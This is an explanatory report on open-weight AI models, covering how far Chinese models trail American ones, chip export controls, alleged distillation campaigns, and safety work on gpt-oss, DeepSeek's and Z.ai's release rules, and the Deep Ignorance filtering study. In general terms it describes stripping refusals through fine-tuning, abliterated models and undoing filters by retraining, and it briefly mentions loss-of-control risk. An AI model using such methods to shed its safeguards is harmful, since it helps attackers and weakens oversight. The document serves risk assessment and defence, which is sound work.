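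Figures from September 2026 suggest that small models were still well behind. According to Mozilla, the best model that could run on a single server scored ten points below the overall leader on an index from the testing company Artificial Analysis, and the best that could run on a single graphics chip scored 23 points below. Even that chip might be a data-centre chip that costs far more than a gaming card.

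## Kimi K3: whether the lag will last

On 16 July 2026 Moonshot announced Kimi K3, which had 2.8 trillion weights, more than any earlier open-weight model. It did so well on some tests that commentators wondered whether the lag of several months was about to disappear. By late November, people close to Z.ai and Moonshot had told Reuters that both companies' next flagship models might be badly delayed. How long the lag lasts depends on chips, money, access to other companies' models and developers' willingness to keep publishing.

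### What Kimi K3 scored

People could use K3 only through Moonshot's own services for the first eleven days. Moonshot published the weights on 27 July, according to SemiAnalysis. They take up about 1.4 terabytes at half a byte each, far too much for a home computer.

Artificial Analysis (2026) gave K3 a score of 57 on its general index the day after the announcement. Only Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored higher, while GLM-5.2 scored 51. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3* (2026) reported that K3 also came second to Fable 5 on a private test of office work, although it took nearly an hour per task. K3 came first in a contest in which people vote on web pages built by different models.

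K3 did much worse on difficult mathematics and hacking. On the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of expert-level problems, it got about 39 per cent right, while some American models scored close to 90 per cent, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot's Kimi K3 outperforms Fable 5 in frontend code*. In 41 ExploitBench tasks set by UK AISI / CAISI, K3 never gained the ability to run its own code on the target, the most serious outcome. The best American models did so in 20 tasks on average. On the simulated network "The Last Ones", K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average, six steps further than GLM-5.2. It completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, compared with six or seven for the best closed models.

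Because of these mixed results, K3's estimated lag depends on the index used. In *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, the blogger scaling01 (2026) calculated that K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index but 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on Epoch's general index (ECI). Agent work and short programming problems, both strengths of K3, make up 58 per cent of the first index. The ECI gives more weight to difficult benchmarks, but K3's score on it was preliminary. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute nevertheless published a report titled "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S*.

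A lag of about five months was short for a Chinese model, but not unprecedented. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, and never by less than four.

### Why cheaper training doesn't close the gap

Training a model to a given standard keeps getting cheaper, because chips cost less and better algorithms need less computation. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) distinguishes two effects. The *access effect* is that a given level of performance costs less each year, so more developers can afford it. Training an image classifier to 93 per cent accuracy on a standard test cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021. The *performance effect* is that a developer who spends the same amount gets a better model.

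In their notation, *p* = *f*<sub>*t*</sub>(*i*) is the performance a developer gets in year *t* by spending *i* dollars on computing. Progress means that *f*<sub>*t*+1</sub>(*i*) is greater than *f*<sub>*t*</sub>(*i*) for every *i*. If all developers benefit equally from the improvements, the biggest spender is still ahead the following year. Smaller developers catch up only where better performance has stopped being useful. Programs that read handwritten digits, for instance, have been above 99 per cent accuracy since the early 2000s, so leading at that task is now worth very little.

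Pilz and colleagues' figures for language models allow a rough estimate of how long a poorer developer would take to match the leader. Training OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later the company Mosaic claimed to match it for a tenth of the price. A developer with a tenth of the leader's budget would therefore trail by about two years if it relied on falling costs alone. Moonshot's claims for K3 imply a similar lag. Moonshot says K3 turns computing power into ability about 2.5 times as efficiently as its previous generation, according to the Beijing Municipal Government's *Beijing-Based Enterprise Releases World's Largest Open-Source LLM*. If that generation was Kimi K2, released a year earlier, a tenfold saving would take two and a half years at that rate.

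The real gap in spending is about that large. In 2025 Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing as the Chinese developers MiniMax and Zhipu (now Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Yet the measured lag is four to seven months, not two years. This may be partly because the gap in spending on any single training run is smaller than the gap in total spending. The followers are probably also learning from the leaders, by copying their methods or training on their models' answers.

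The two-year figure is also a rough estimate of how long the leaders could keep a dangerous ability to themselves if nobody could copy them at all. After that, a developer with a tenth of their original budget could train a model with the same ability and publish it.

### How a constant lag can hide a growing difference

The difference between what closed and open-weight models can do can grow even if the lag stays at four months. Suppose the length of programming task that each can complete doubles every four months, which is about the recent pace according to scaling01. If closed models can now complete tasks that take a person 16 hours, open-weight models can do 8-hour tasks, a difference of 8 hours. A year later, after three more doublings, closed models can do 128-hour tasks and open-weight models 64-hour ones. The difference is then 64 hours, more than a week and a half of full-time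 work.

This growth matters to a company choosing between models, because it cares how much more work the better one can do. It matters less to someone preparing for a particular attack, who needs to know when an open-weight model will be able to carry it out. In this example, that is always four months after a closed model can.

Progress on the ECI also sped up by 90 per cent in April 2024, according to Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up*, so a lag of the same length now means a gap of nearly twice as many points. In *On Kimi K3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz guessed that K3 was about six months behind, which he thought was fewer months than before, "but the months are denser now".

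### American chip controls

Since 2022 American companies have needed a licence to ship Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip of its day, to China. Chinese developers could apparently still rent such chips in other countries, and Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand became some of the largest importers of them, according to The National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026). The Commerce Department tried to end this with a rule that took effect on 19 November 2026.

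The rule requires a licence when a data centre gives a company based in China access to more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", according to The National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). That is the capacity of about 750 H100s. A developer can't avoid the limit by splitting a job between several centres, because the rule adds their capacity together. The rule also covers foreign companies that train a model on a Chinese company's behalf, as Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026) explains. Some operators that were already providing such services may continue without a licence until 17 February 2027.

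A developer could still train modest models within the limit. Chips totalling 12 million units can do 750,000 trillion calculations a second on 16-bit numbers at full speed. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek's R1, released in January 2025, took about 4 × 10<sup>24</sup> calculations to train. At 40 per cent of full speed, the chips would need about five months to train R1. Epoch's highly speculative estimate for OpenAI's o1 is ten times larger, so training o1 would take them more than four years. Using 8-bit numbers could halve these times, but a developer that wanted to train a new flagship model would still need a licence, chips in China or a supplier willing to break the rule.

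Most of what is known about the effects on Chinese developers comes from unnamed people who spoke to Reuters for *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development*, published in The Business Times. Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5, which has roughly 3 trillion weights, in November, but one person thought it might now come out in the first quarter of 2027 or later. Moonshot rents much of its computing power abroad. It expects the usual six-month gap between its major models to grow to a year or longer if it loses all of that computing power, and its next flagship, Kimi K4, might not appear until the middle of 2027.

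The new rule had only just come into force, so it doesn't explain why GLM-5.5 missed its November date. One person partly blamed the delay on closed developers' measures against distillation. The rule may be milder in practice than it looks, because the government will consider licence applications case by case.

The lag grows by a month every month until somebody publishes a better open-weight model. K3 was about five months behind when Moonshot announced it. If it were still the best open-weight model a year later, the lag would be about 17 months. That is unlikely, because developers can improve an existing model without the enormous first stage of training that a new flagship needs. Z.ai did this with GLM-5.4, which it released on 23 November.

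Chinese chips could eventually make up for the shortage. In August 2025 DeepSeek delayed a model after failing to train it on Huawei chips, according to Semafor's *DeepSeek delays new model over Huawei chip failure* (2025). Z.ai and DeepSeek have been working with Huawei since then, and the consultant Paul Triolo told VOA that 2027 would be "a critical year" for learning whether such systems can sustain long training runs. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution expects the gap with American models to widen in the near term. He also thinks switching to domestic chips could make Chinese developers less vulnerable to American restrictions later, in which case the controls would have slowed those developers for a time but lost some of their future effect.

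### The dispute over distillation

In February 2026 Anthropic published *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), which accused DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to conduct more than 16 million exchanges with Claude and train their own models on the answers. Anthropic attributed 3.4 million of the exchanges to Moonshot, partly because request metadata matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff, according to TechInformed's *Anthropic accuses Chinese AI labs of Claude distillation*. When Anthropic launched a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax switched nearly half of its traffic to that model within a day.

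By September Anthropic had linked nearly 200 million exchanges to suspected campaigns by Alibaba, Moonshot, Z.ai and other Chinese developers. OpenAI said it had disrupted an attempt to extract its models' hidden reasoning and connected part of the activity to people associated with Moonshot.

Moonshot told a Chinese newspaper in July that K3's gains came from original changes to the model's architecture, and denied that distillation explained them. Distillation may still have contributed, because a developer can improve a model's design and also train it on a rival's answers. Anthropic's figures cover how many answers Moonshot collected, but not how much those answers improved K3.

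Experiments with published models give some idea of how much distillation helps. DeepSeek trained several smaller models on the answers of its R1 model. On a test of graduate-level science, R1 scored 72 per cent, a smaller model with 32 billion weights scored 62 per cent, and one with 1.5 billion scored 34 per cent. In Epoch AI's newsletter, Anson Ho guessed, with low confidence, from this and similar evidence that distillation could cut the computing power needed by a factor of several, but less than ten. Distillation also requires surprisingly little data. About 4 billion tokens are enough to distil R1, and MiniMax may have got 100 billion from Claude.

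However, a model can't learn everything from a better model's answers. Modern models also learn by attempting tasks and getting rewarded for success, and a developer has to set up that training and pay for it. This is one reason Nathan Lambert, who writes about open models, is sceptical about distillation's importance. In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), he predicted that restricting distillation would not determine the balance between open and closed models.

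Reuters' sources described a larger effect, saying that better safeguards had slowed both Z.ai and Moonshot. One said Moonshot had begun to distil from Google's and Meta's models instead. If that is true, Anthropic and OpenAI can make distillation harder but can't stop it by themselves, because a follower can use whichever strong model is least protected. Reuters' sources and Lambert could both be right if the safeguards delay a few releases and developers then find other data.

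### Money and the willingness to publish

Lambert thinks the race will depend largely on which companies can keep paying for it. He expected Chinese developers of open-weight models to have trouble raising money as early as the end of 2026, and the effect to show in their models three to nine months later. According to the November reports, the delays were due to chips and safeguards, not money, so the reports don't confirm his prediction.

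Demand for open-weight models is high. Fireworks, an American company that hosts them, was processing over 40 trillion tokens a day by August, twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March, according to *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026). But when another company hosts a model, the developer may receive little or none of the revenue.

Moonshot charges $15 per million output tokens for K3, up from $4 for K2.6, which suggests that it needs more income or has higher costs. In Artificial Analysis' tests K3 cost $0.94 per task, only slightly less than GPT-5.6 Sol at $1.04 and almost three times as much as GLM-5.2, although Axios' *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei says he does not support open-weight AI ban* described it as approaching the American frontier "at a fraction of the cost".

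The lag also depends on what developers choose to publish. If Moonshot and Z.ai kept their best models closed, open-weight models would fall further behind even if Chinese AI kept improving at the same pace. Companies have switched in both directions. In July 2024 Meta's Mark Zuckerberg published an essay called "Open Source AI is the Path Forward", but by April 2026 the company was reportedly preparing a closed model, with open versions to follow "eventually". Alibaba had also begun to favour closed releases. Baidu, by contrast, gave up its commitment to closed models after the success of DeepSeek's R1.

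Chip shortages may encourage Chinese companies to release their models' weights. Mint's *China has top-flight AI models. But it is struggling to run them* argued in 2025 that a developer without enough chips to serve its customers can release the weights and let foreign companies with better hardware host the model. American chip controls could therefore delay new Chinese models while giving their developers another reason to release the weights.

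The Chinese government could still limit open releases. The day after Moonshot announced K3, President Xi Jinping urged an AI conference in Shanghai to encourage open source, but The Wire China (2026) suggested that limits might now be necessary. DeepSeek has since adopted its own rules on what it will release. The lag would grow substantially from companies no longer publishing weights only if nearly all the strong developers stopped, since a single one that continued could keep it short.

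### Forecasts and how they could fail

The reported delays make a longer lag in 2027 more likely than a shorter one, but the reports rely on anonymous sources, and the delays depend partly on how the American government handles licences. Most published forecasts were made before the reports.

Ho thought in April 2026 that the gap between American and Chinese AI was unlikely to narrow much over the next two or three years, because of export controls and the difficulty of expanding chip production in China. A series of Chinese models within a month or two of the best American ones on the ECI would refute this prediction if it came before about 2028, but one good model wouldn't. He was much less certain about the longer term.

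Lambert expects American closed developers "to clearly draw ahead" except in programming, where public code and tasks that can be checked automatically should help open models stay close. His prediction is hard to test with benchmarks because he believes closed models have useful qualities that benchmarks miss. K3's second place on a private test of office work already counts slightly against him. Stronger evidence against him would be large numbers of office workers choosing open-weight models for varied daily tasks, or open-weight models staying just as close on new private tests through 2027.

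Cloutier and colleagues found the opposite trend, with the lag shrinking. They divided the history of language models into three eras and measured how long open models took to match the first important closed models of each. Matching OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in September 2024, took about eight and a half months. In the current era of agents, matching Claude Opus 4.5 took 4.8 months and matching GPT-5.2 took six. They describe the lag as halving with each era, which would make it two or three months in the next. But three eras are a small sample, and they chose the start of each one in hindsight. They also preferred Fable 5 for their own work, even though K3 scored higher on their tests. The pattern would break if the first closed model of a new kind went unmatched for six months or more.

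The easiest forecast to check is scaling01's, which gives 7 March 2027 as the central date for a Chinese model to reach 161 points on the ECI, the estimated score of Anthropic's Mythos Preview from April 2026. That would be eleven months after Mythos Preview, and the 90 per cent range runs from 28 December 2026 to 18 June 2027. A separate calculation from Moonshot's trend gave 23 December 2026, with a range ending on 22 February 2027. If Kimi K4 really is delayed until the middle of 2027, Moonshot will probably miss that range unless an improved version of K3 reaches 161 first.

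## gpt-oss and DeepSeek's release rules: judging a model as if nothing restrained it

A developer that publishes a model's weights can't know which tools other people will connect to it or how they will retrain it. But it can test the most dangerous combinations first and keep the weights private if the results are bad enough. OpenAI ran such tests on gpt-oss before publishing it in August 2025, and in December 2026 DeepSeek announced release rules that are partly based on the same idea. The tests are useful only if they come close to the worst that anyone will later do with the model, and somebody still has to decide how much danger is too much.

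### How OpenAI attacked its own model

Developers of open-weight models had usually reported how often a model refused dangerous requests. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) objected that refusal rates describe only the published version, which an attacker can retrain. They therefore retrained gpt-oss-120b themselves to make it as capable as possible in biology and hacking, which they called malicious fine-tuning.

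The assumed attacker had technical skill, good training software and millions of dollars to spend on computing. He could improve an existing model but couldn't build one as good as gpt-oss from scratch.

The researchers first rewarded the model for complying with harmful requests until it refused almost none of them. With some care, they did this without lowering its scores on ordinary science questions. They then trained it separately for biology, with a web browser and specialist material, and for hacking, with a command line, security-testing programs, a browser and 264 practice puzzles. For the hacking training, they blocked websites that contained the solutions. They were trying to estimate what Sharkey and colleagues call the model's absolute capabilities, rather than what it could do in one product.

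OpenAI also tracks a third danger, that a model could speed up AI development. The researchers left this out because they thought gpt-oss was far from a worrying level and that a little more training was unlikely to change that. They described their methods only in general terms and did not release the retrained model.

### What the tests found

OpenAI's safety rules, the Preparedness Framework, define a "High" capability level for each danger. In biology, a model reaches High if it could give a novice meaningful help in creating a known biological threat. The researchers compared gpt-oss with o3, a closed OpenAI model that the company had judged below High, and with open-weight models from DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

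The retrained gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on one of four OpenAI biology tests and did worse on the other three. On four more tests, run with the non-profit SecureBio, it scored about the same as o3 on average and three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1 with a browser. Retraining had a large effect where the original model refused to answer. On long written questions about biological threats, the published version scored zero, while the retrained one scored above the human experts' baseline of about 20 per cent. It still did worse than experts at finding mistakes in laboratory procedures, even though the researchers had created training data for that task.

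The hacking results were much weaker. The extra training raised scores on professional-level puzzles by less than the margin of error, and no version of gpt-oss did better than o3. In five simulated networks, no model succeeded without hints. The retrained model often didn't use its browser, managed its time badly and abandoned promising approaches.

Wallace and colleagues concluded that publishing gpt-oss might add slightly to the biological abilities available from open-weight models but would not significantly advance the frontier. That conclusion contributed to OpenAI's decision to release it. The comparison with other open-weight models probably overstated the added danger, because the researchers had retrained gpt-oss but not the others.

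The comparison with o3 is less reassuring. The testing organisation METR (2025), which reviewed OpenAI's methods, noted that o3 was already close to the High level. It had passed the expert baseline on three of four biology tests, all except the test of laboratory procedures. A model slightly worse than o3 could therefore still be close to High. OpenAI can also cut off an attacker's access to o3, but not to gpt-oss.

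### DeepSeek's three levels

DeepSeek's release practices needed much more improvement. When it published V3.2 in December 2025, the model's documentation mentioned no safety tests before release, as Transformer complained. In *DeepSeek AI conducts undisclosed risk evaluation amid heightened Chinese regulatory scrutiny*, Chang and Hsiao relayed a report that the company had assessed its models' most serious risks internally, but it had not published the results.

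On 3 December 2026 DeepSeek published a 12-page summary of its policy on what it calls systemic risks. The policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct, change or shut down a model. DeepSeek assigns a model a separate level for each area by comparing it with other companies' models, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek sets safety conditions for releasing its most capable model weights* (2026).

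| Level | The model's ability in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The usual safety evaluations |
| L2 | At least equal to the strongest open-weight model, but below the frontier | An analysis against DeepSeek's red lines, strict safeguards and committee approval |
| L3 | At or above the frontier | Committee approval and a documented margin of safety below the red line |

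A red line marks a risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. At L3, the company must keep the weights private unless its own analysis shows that the remaining risk is far enough below that line. IT之家 reported that at L2 DeepSeek must also consider a staged release.

If the risk is unacceptable, DeepSeek can postpone the release, choose another version of the model or remove the dangerous ability, according to 凤凰网科技's *DeepSeek披露AI系统性风险管理政策，设模型开源红线* (2026). Removing the ability would help only if users could not easily restore it through fine-tuning.

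DeepSeek assesses downloadable weights separately from its website and API. The filters on its servers do not come with the weights, so DeepSeek leaves them out when it tests any model it plans to publish, as 刘 (2026) explains in *DeepSeek发布AI风险管理政策，最强模型开源将面临更严审核*, an article from the Chinese business news service Yicai. The tested model is therefore closer to what a downloader gets than DeepSeek's own app is. But a model without outside filters may still refuse requests because of its training, and OpenAI's researchers removed those refusals too. Press accounts of the policy do not make clear whether DeepSeek does the same.

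DeepSeek argues that risk depends on a model's inclinations, the resources it can use and where people deploy it, as well as on its abilities. A model that can deceive people but isn't inclined to poses a different risk from one that is inclined to, so the company tests inclinations too. For published weights, these tests are of little use for judging the risk from a determined attacker, who can supply the resources and retrain the inclinations. They are more relevant to ordinary users, who mostly run a model unmodified and may suffer accidents like those Fangcun's shutdown tests looked for.

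The L3 rule may not have affected any release yet. DeepSeek's V4-Pro did worse than GLM-5.2 in AISI's hacking tests, so by that comparison it would have been at L1 for hacking. The policy will get a harder test when DeepSeek has commercial reasons to publish a model that matches the best closed models in a dangerous area.

### Publishing in stages

Z.ai delayed releasing the weights of GLM-5.3 by two weeks in August 2026. It first let vetted security partners test the model in controlled settings, then offered wider access, including through its API, and published the weights only after finishing its safety evaluations. Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) describe this sequence in *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, which the safety organisation Concordia AI wrote with Z.ai.

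During the early stages, a developer can still correct or withdraw the model, and outside testers may find something the developer's staff missed. Software makers can also start repairing weaknesses that the model finds, though two weeks is very little time for that. Testers have to anticipate what users will try later, such as the attacks on Firefox that Epoch ran with GLM-5.3.

Tse and colleagues sort models into three zones. A developer can publish a green-zone model in full only if the risk would still be acceptable after someone removed its refusals or retrained it to do harm. For a yellow-zone model, they recommend a staged release or restricted access, perhaps through an API while the developer decides whether to release the weights. A red-zone model stays unpublished until the developer has evaluated it again.

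They also argue that an open-weight model should count as dangerous at a lower level of ability than a closed one, because its developer can't monitor users or close their accounts. Their description of possible attackers makes this more persuasive, because an ordinary user doesn't need the skill to retrain a model if a professional team can do it and share the result. A developer therefore has to plan for both the most skilled person who might alter the model and the least cautious person who might then run it.

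In their framework, the acceptable level of danger also depends on how well a society can withstand harm, for instance whether companies that make DNA to order screen their orders. This makes sense for a service offered in one country. But published weights also reach countries with weak defences, so good defences in the developer's own country are not enough to justify a release.

Unlike DeepSeek, Tse and colleagues leave loss of control off their list of risks because they see no substantial evidence that open weights make it worse. They promise to add it if such evidence appears. There is already some reason to expect that open weights do make it worse, since someone running their own copy can give an agent wider permissions with nobody else watching.

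### What later users might add

OpenAI's researchers acknowledged that they might have underestimated gpt-oss. Their training dataset was fairly small and included no examples of attacks on previously unknown flaws in real software. They also used simple scaffolds. Earlier studies had found that more elaborate ones, which help an agent track its work and delegate parts of it, could improve hacking results.

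This matters because most failures in the hacking tests came from poor work habits, such as misusing tools or giving up too early, not from a lack of security knowledge. Better scaffolds may correct some of these habits without changing the weights. A larger token budget can also help, as Lyptus found with GPT-5.3-Codex.

Wallace and colleagues tried several other ways to improve the hacking scores, and none added more than four percentage points. They also estimated that gpt-oss would solve about three quarters of the professional-level puzzles if it had 367 attempts at each. They thought so many attempts would deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system, but might be practical for a well-funded attacker searching public code on his own machines. Falling prices make that easier. AISI paid $1.19 for one run of V4-Pro on its simulated network. At that price, 367 attempts would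 cost about $440, although the tasks and models are different.

OpenAI also chose what kind of attacker to consider. METR gave the example of a biology start-up that retrains gpt-oss extensively for legitimate work and publishes the new weights, which other people then develop further. OpenAI put this outside the scope of the review. Yet it is a plausible way for dangerous abilities to spread, because the final user could build on the start-up's work without having its budget, even if the start-up intended no harm.

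Another possible gap is that an attacker could restore knowledge the developer tried to leave out. OpenAI had roughly halved some biological material in gpt-oss's training data. The model still did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a similar OpenAI model trained without that reduction. Wallace and colleagues took this to suggest that an attacker might gain little by putting the material back, though they acknowledged that further training on the omitted documents could make the model more dangerous.

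Tse and colleagues recommend testing again after any important change to a model's training, tools or form of release. A developer can do this for its next model. But if a new test shows that an already published model is too dangerous, the developer can only warn people and help them defend themselves.

### A standard that moves with other models

DeepSeek's levels depend on what other companies have released. Suppose the best open-weight model scores 60 on a hacking test, the best closed model scores 80, and DeepSeek has a new model that scores 70. The new model is at L2, so DeepSeek must analyse it against the red line before publishing. If a rival then publishes an open-weight model that scores 72, DeepSeek's unchanged model drops to L1 and DeepSeek no longer has to do that analysis. A model that scores 82 would begin at L3 but drop to L2 once somebody released a closed model that scored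 90, provided DeepSeek kept its comparisons up to date.

The argument for this approach is that an attacker could use the rival's model anyway, so publishing a slightly weaker one adds little danger. OpenAI gave this argument more weight for gpt-oss than for its earlier releases because it could do little after publication. But small additions can add up. Ten releases that each score two points higher than the last raise the best available score by 20 points, even if every developer correctly reports that its own contribution was small. Wallace and colleagues warned about this themselves and said developers should also consider the total risk. Tse and colleagues recommend periodic reviews of the cumulative trend.

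Relative levels also let careless developers influence careful ones. If one company publishes a very capable model without testing it, that model becomes the new baseline for L1, and DeepSeek can publish anything weaker under its lightest rules. This resembles the weakest-actor argument, applied to developers instead of users.

The red lines could prevent much of this if DeepSeek defines them by the harm a model could do, because they would not have to change when rivals improved. OpenAI's High level in biology has a similar advantage, since it depends on how much a model could help a novice and not on what competitors have released. However, DeepSeek's policy does not require the red-line analysis at L1.

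The choice of test can change the level too. Under DeepSeek's rules, GLM-5.3's reported score for finding known software flaws would suggest L3 for hacking, but its score for turning flaws into attacks would suggest L2.

### Who decides that the margin is large enough

METR's review shows that outside experts can improve a developer's tests, though their influence here was limited. METR made 17 recommendations, and OpenAI adopted nine. For instance, OpenAI corrected a fault that had inflated scores on the laboratory-procedure test and reran all the models. But it accepted only suggestions it could carry out within 14 business days, and it did not ask METR whether to publish the weights.

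METR also asked for clear criteria for deciding that a model had reached High. OpenAI replied that its judgement was "holistic" and drew on test results, likely threats, safeguards and other evidence. When METR asked again, OpenAI said it had set thresholds for biology in advance but did not reveal them. METR could therefore check much of the testing but not whether the thresholds were sensible. METR had also signed a nondisclosure agreement, and OpenAI had to approve its report. At OpenAI's request, METR removed one reference to an unpublished draft, but said this did not change its conclusions.

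DeepSeek's margin of safety is even harder for outsiders to check, because the policy requires only an internal record of it. The company describes the policy as an internal framework, according to 每日经济新闻's *DeepSeek发布AI系统性风险管理政策* (2026). The committee that approves releases at L2 and above has at least seven members from management and the safety, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It can invite outside experts when it sees a need. 刘 doubts that companies will strictly keep such promises when safety conflicts with commercial interests.

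DeepSeek has taken some steps towards outside scrutiny. It promises to publish a model card, a document describing the model, with every general-purpose release. *刚刚，DeepSeek改写规则！不是所有模型都能开源* (程, 2026) reports that DeepSeek also commissioned Concordia AI to assess V4-Pro-0813, and that Concordia published its findings on 25 November. This is better than the release of V3.2, when DeepSeek said nothing about safety tests. But DeepSeek chose the assessor, and assessing one model does not commit the company to letting anyone examine its reasons for publishing the next.

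Outside review would be most valuable before an L3 release, because DeepSeek cannot take the weights back if it wrongly publishes a model. If it wrongly keeps one private, researchers and businesses lose the use of it for a while, but the company can still publish it later.

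## Deep Ignorance: limiting what the weights themselves can do

Once a model's weights are published, the only safeguards that remain are those in the weights, and fine-tuning can remove trained-in refusals. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tried to keep dangerous knowledge out of the weights by removing it from the training data. Their models withstood far more retraining than models with other safeguards, but could still use the missing information when somebody supplied it.

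### Models that no longer refuse

*Consiglieres in the Shadow* (2025), a study of AI in cybercrime, searched more than 700,000 language models on Hugging Face and found 11,598 "uncensored" ones, which answer requests that ordinary models refuse. People created 42 of them in April 2023 and 872 in March 2025. The number of "abliterated" models, one type of uncensored model, grew from about 600 in 2024 to more than 6,000 by May 2026, according to WXXI News' *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'*.

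In a September 2026 count, *Uncensored Open-weight Models* (2026) identified 12,360 Hugging Face pages connected with the removal of safeguards. Of these, 3,471 offered an original modified model and 8,164 offered compressed copies, which would remain if Hugging Face deleted the originals. The researchers also found 1,643 applications on GitHub that used or recommended an uncensored model, so a user may not need to look for one. They used GPT-5 to sort the pages, which probably introduced some errors.

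Uncensored models also have legitimate uses. Security researchers use them to study attacks, and police can use them to simulate terrorist plots. The evidence of harmful use is mostly anecdotal. For example, WXXI News reported that someone in a pro-ISIS chat room claimed to have used an uncensored model to research explosives.

Hosts have done little to limit the supply. Hugging Face had marked only 1,916 of the 11,598 models covered in *Consiglieres in the Shadow*, or 16.5 per cent, as unsuitable for all audiences. It could restrict access to models made for harmful purposes, but a police analyst and a criminal can use the same file. Philipp Emanuel Weidmann, who wrote a popular tool for removing refusals, told NPR that he was working to keep the tool available if hosts took such models down. He objects to a few large companies deciding what everyone else may ask.

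### How the filter worked

O'Brien and colleagues at the research group EleutherAI, the UK's AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford trained several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights, on 550 billion tokens of text. The models differed only in their training data, so the researchers could attribute differences in the results to the filter.

They began with scientific papers that experts had labelled as related to biological threats. From these, an AI model extracted 6,178 terms that rarely appear in other writing. A simple program then searched more than 400 million documents for the terms and kept any document with fewer than two, which was over 90 per cent of them. The researchers handled the rest in one of two ways:

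- The *strong filter* discarded every document with two or more terms, about 8 per cent of the main training data and 9 per cent of the data for a shorter final phase.
- The *weak filter* did the same in the main phase. In the final phase it passed the suspicious documents to a small AI classifier, which judged their content and rescued the harmless ones. This reduced the share discarded in that phase to about 5 per cent.

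The word list caught 98 per cent of the relevant documents in a test, but between 42 and 56 per cent of the documents it flagged were harmless. Even with the classifier in both phases, filtering added only 0.83 per cent to the computing needed for training, and it took about a day and a half on 80 data-centre chips. A failed filter could add much more. Casper and colleagues point out that a developer may discover the failure only at the end of a long training run, and then have to start again.

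To measure what the models had learned, the researchers used WMDP-Bio, a public multiple-choice test of biology related to threats but harmless in itself. The test is easy to game, since always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46 per cent. They therefore dropped 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. They also made a harder version, in which the model rates each answer separately and can't compare it with the others. The scores, in per cent, were:

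| Model | Threat questions, multiple choice | Threat questions, answers rated separately | Average of four general tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43 | 36 | 56 |
| Strong filter | 35 | 24 | 56 |
| Weak filter | 34 | 27 | 58 |

Guessing would score 25 per cent on either set of threat questions. The filtered models scored close to that on the harder set and nine or ten points above it on the other, perhaps because they could still use clues in the answer options.

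The strong filter lowered the average on the general tests by about half a point. The weak filter seemed to raise it by nearly two points, but almost all of the gain came from a single reading test, so this is poor evidence that filtering improves a model. More importantly, neither filter did much damage, even though both removed a great deal of harmless text.

The researchers stopped training the unfiltered model once it could answer half the questions on the full WMDP-Bio test, and it was weaker than other open-weight models of its size. The experiment therefore shows that filtering can keep a small model from learning a subject it would otherwise have learned only moderately well.

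### Putting the knowledge back

The researchers then tried to undo the filtering by retraining the filtered models on the collection of papers that the test's questions came from. The retraining ran for up to 10,000 steps, each a small adjustment of the weights, and covered about 300 million tokens. It took 17 hours on two data-centre chips. The models' scores rose but stayed noticeably below those of the unfiltered model.

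EleutherAI's *Deep Ignorance*, a plainer account of the work, calls this "resistance" rather than "robustness" because the group does not expect filtering to withstand an unlimited amount of good data. A University of Oxford (2025) statement quoted Casper as saying the filtered model had "no basis for acquiring dangerous capabilities, even after further training attempts", but the rising scores do not support such a strong claim.

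Seventeen hours of retraining on two chips is not a serious obstacle, and O'Brien and colleagues concede that anyone who can run 100 steps can run thousands more. They think the training data would be harder to get. Producing the WMDP datasets and tests reportedly cost more than $200,000, and dangerous material should take more expertise to collect than this harmless substitute. But nobody knows how much dangerous material an attacker would need, and only one person has to collect it, because everyone else can download the retrained model.

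Filtering gives better protection against people who have no such data. Retraining the filtered models on harmless Wikipedia articles did not improve their knowledge of biological threats, but the same retraining quickly undid circuit breaking, a rival safeguard. Filtering's resistance to this retraining is a practical advantage, because many organisations fine-tune open-weight models for ordinary work and could accidentally remove a fragile safeguard.

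### Looking up what the model never learned

The main weakness of filtering is that a filtered model can still use information supplied in its prompt. The researchers had Claude write 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. A filtered model scored close to chance without the abstract, but did nearly as well as the unfiltered model when the abstract was in its prompt. An agent with a web browser could find such a text by itself.

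Sharkey and colleagues would call the search tool an affordance, and it restores a capability that filtering had removed. The knowledge remains within the model's absolute capabilities as long as the text exists and somebody can supply it. Filtering therefore works fully only if someone also controls what the model can read, and a developer gives up that control when it publishes the weights.

A closed-model developer could use the same effect by training a filtered model and connecting it to a database of sensitive biology only for scientists whose identities it had checked. Other users would get the filtered model without the database. If the weights were public, anyone could connect their own database.

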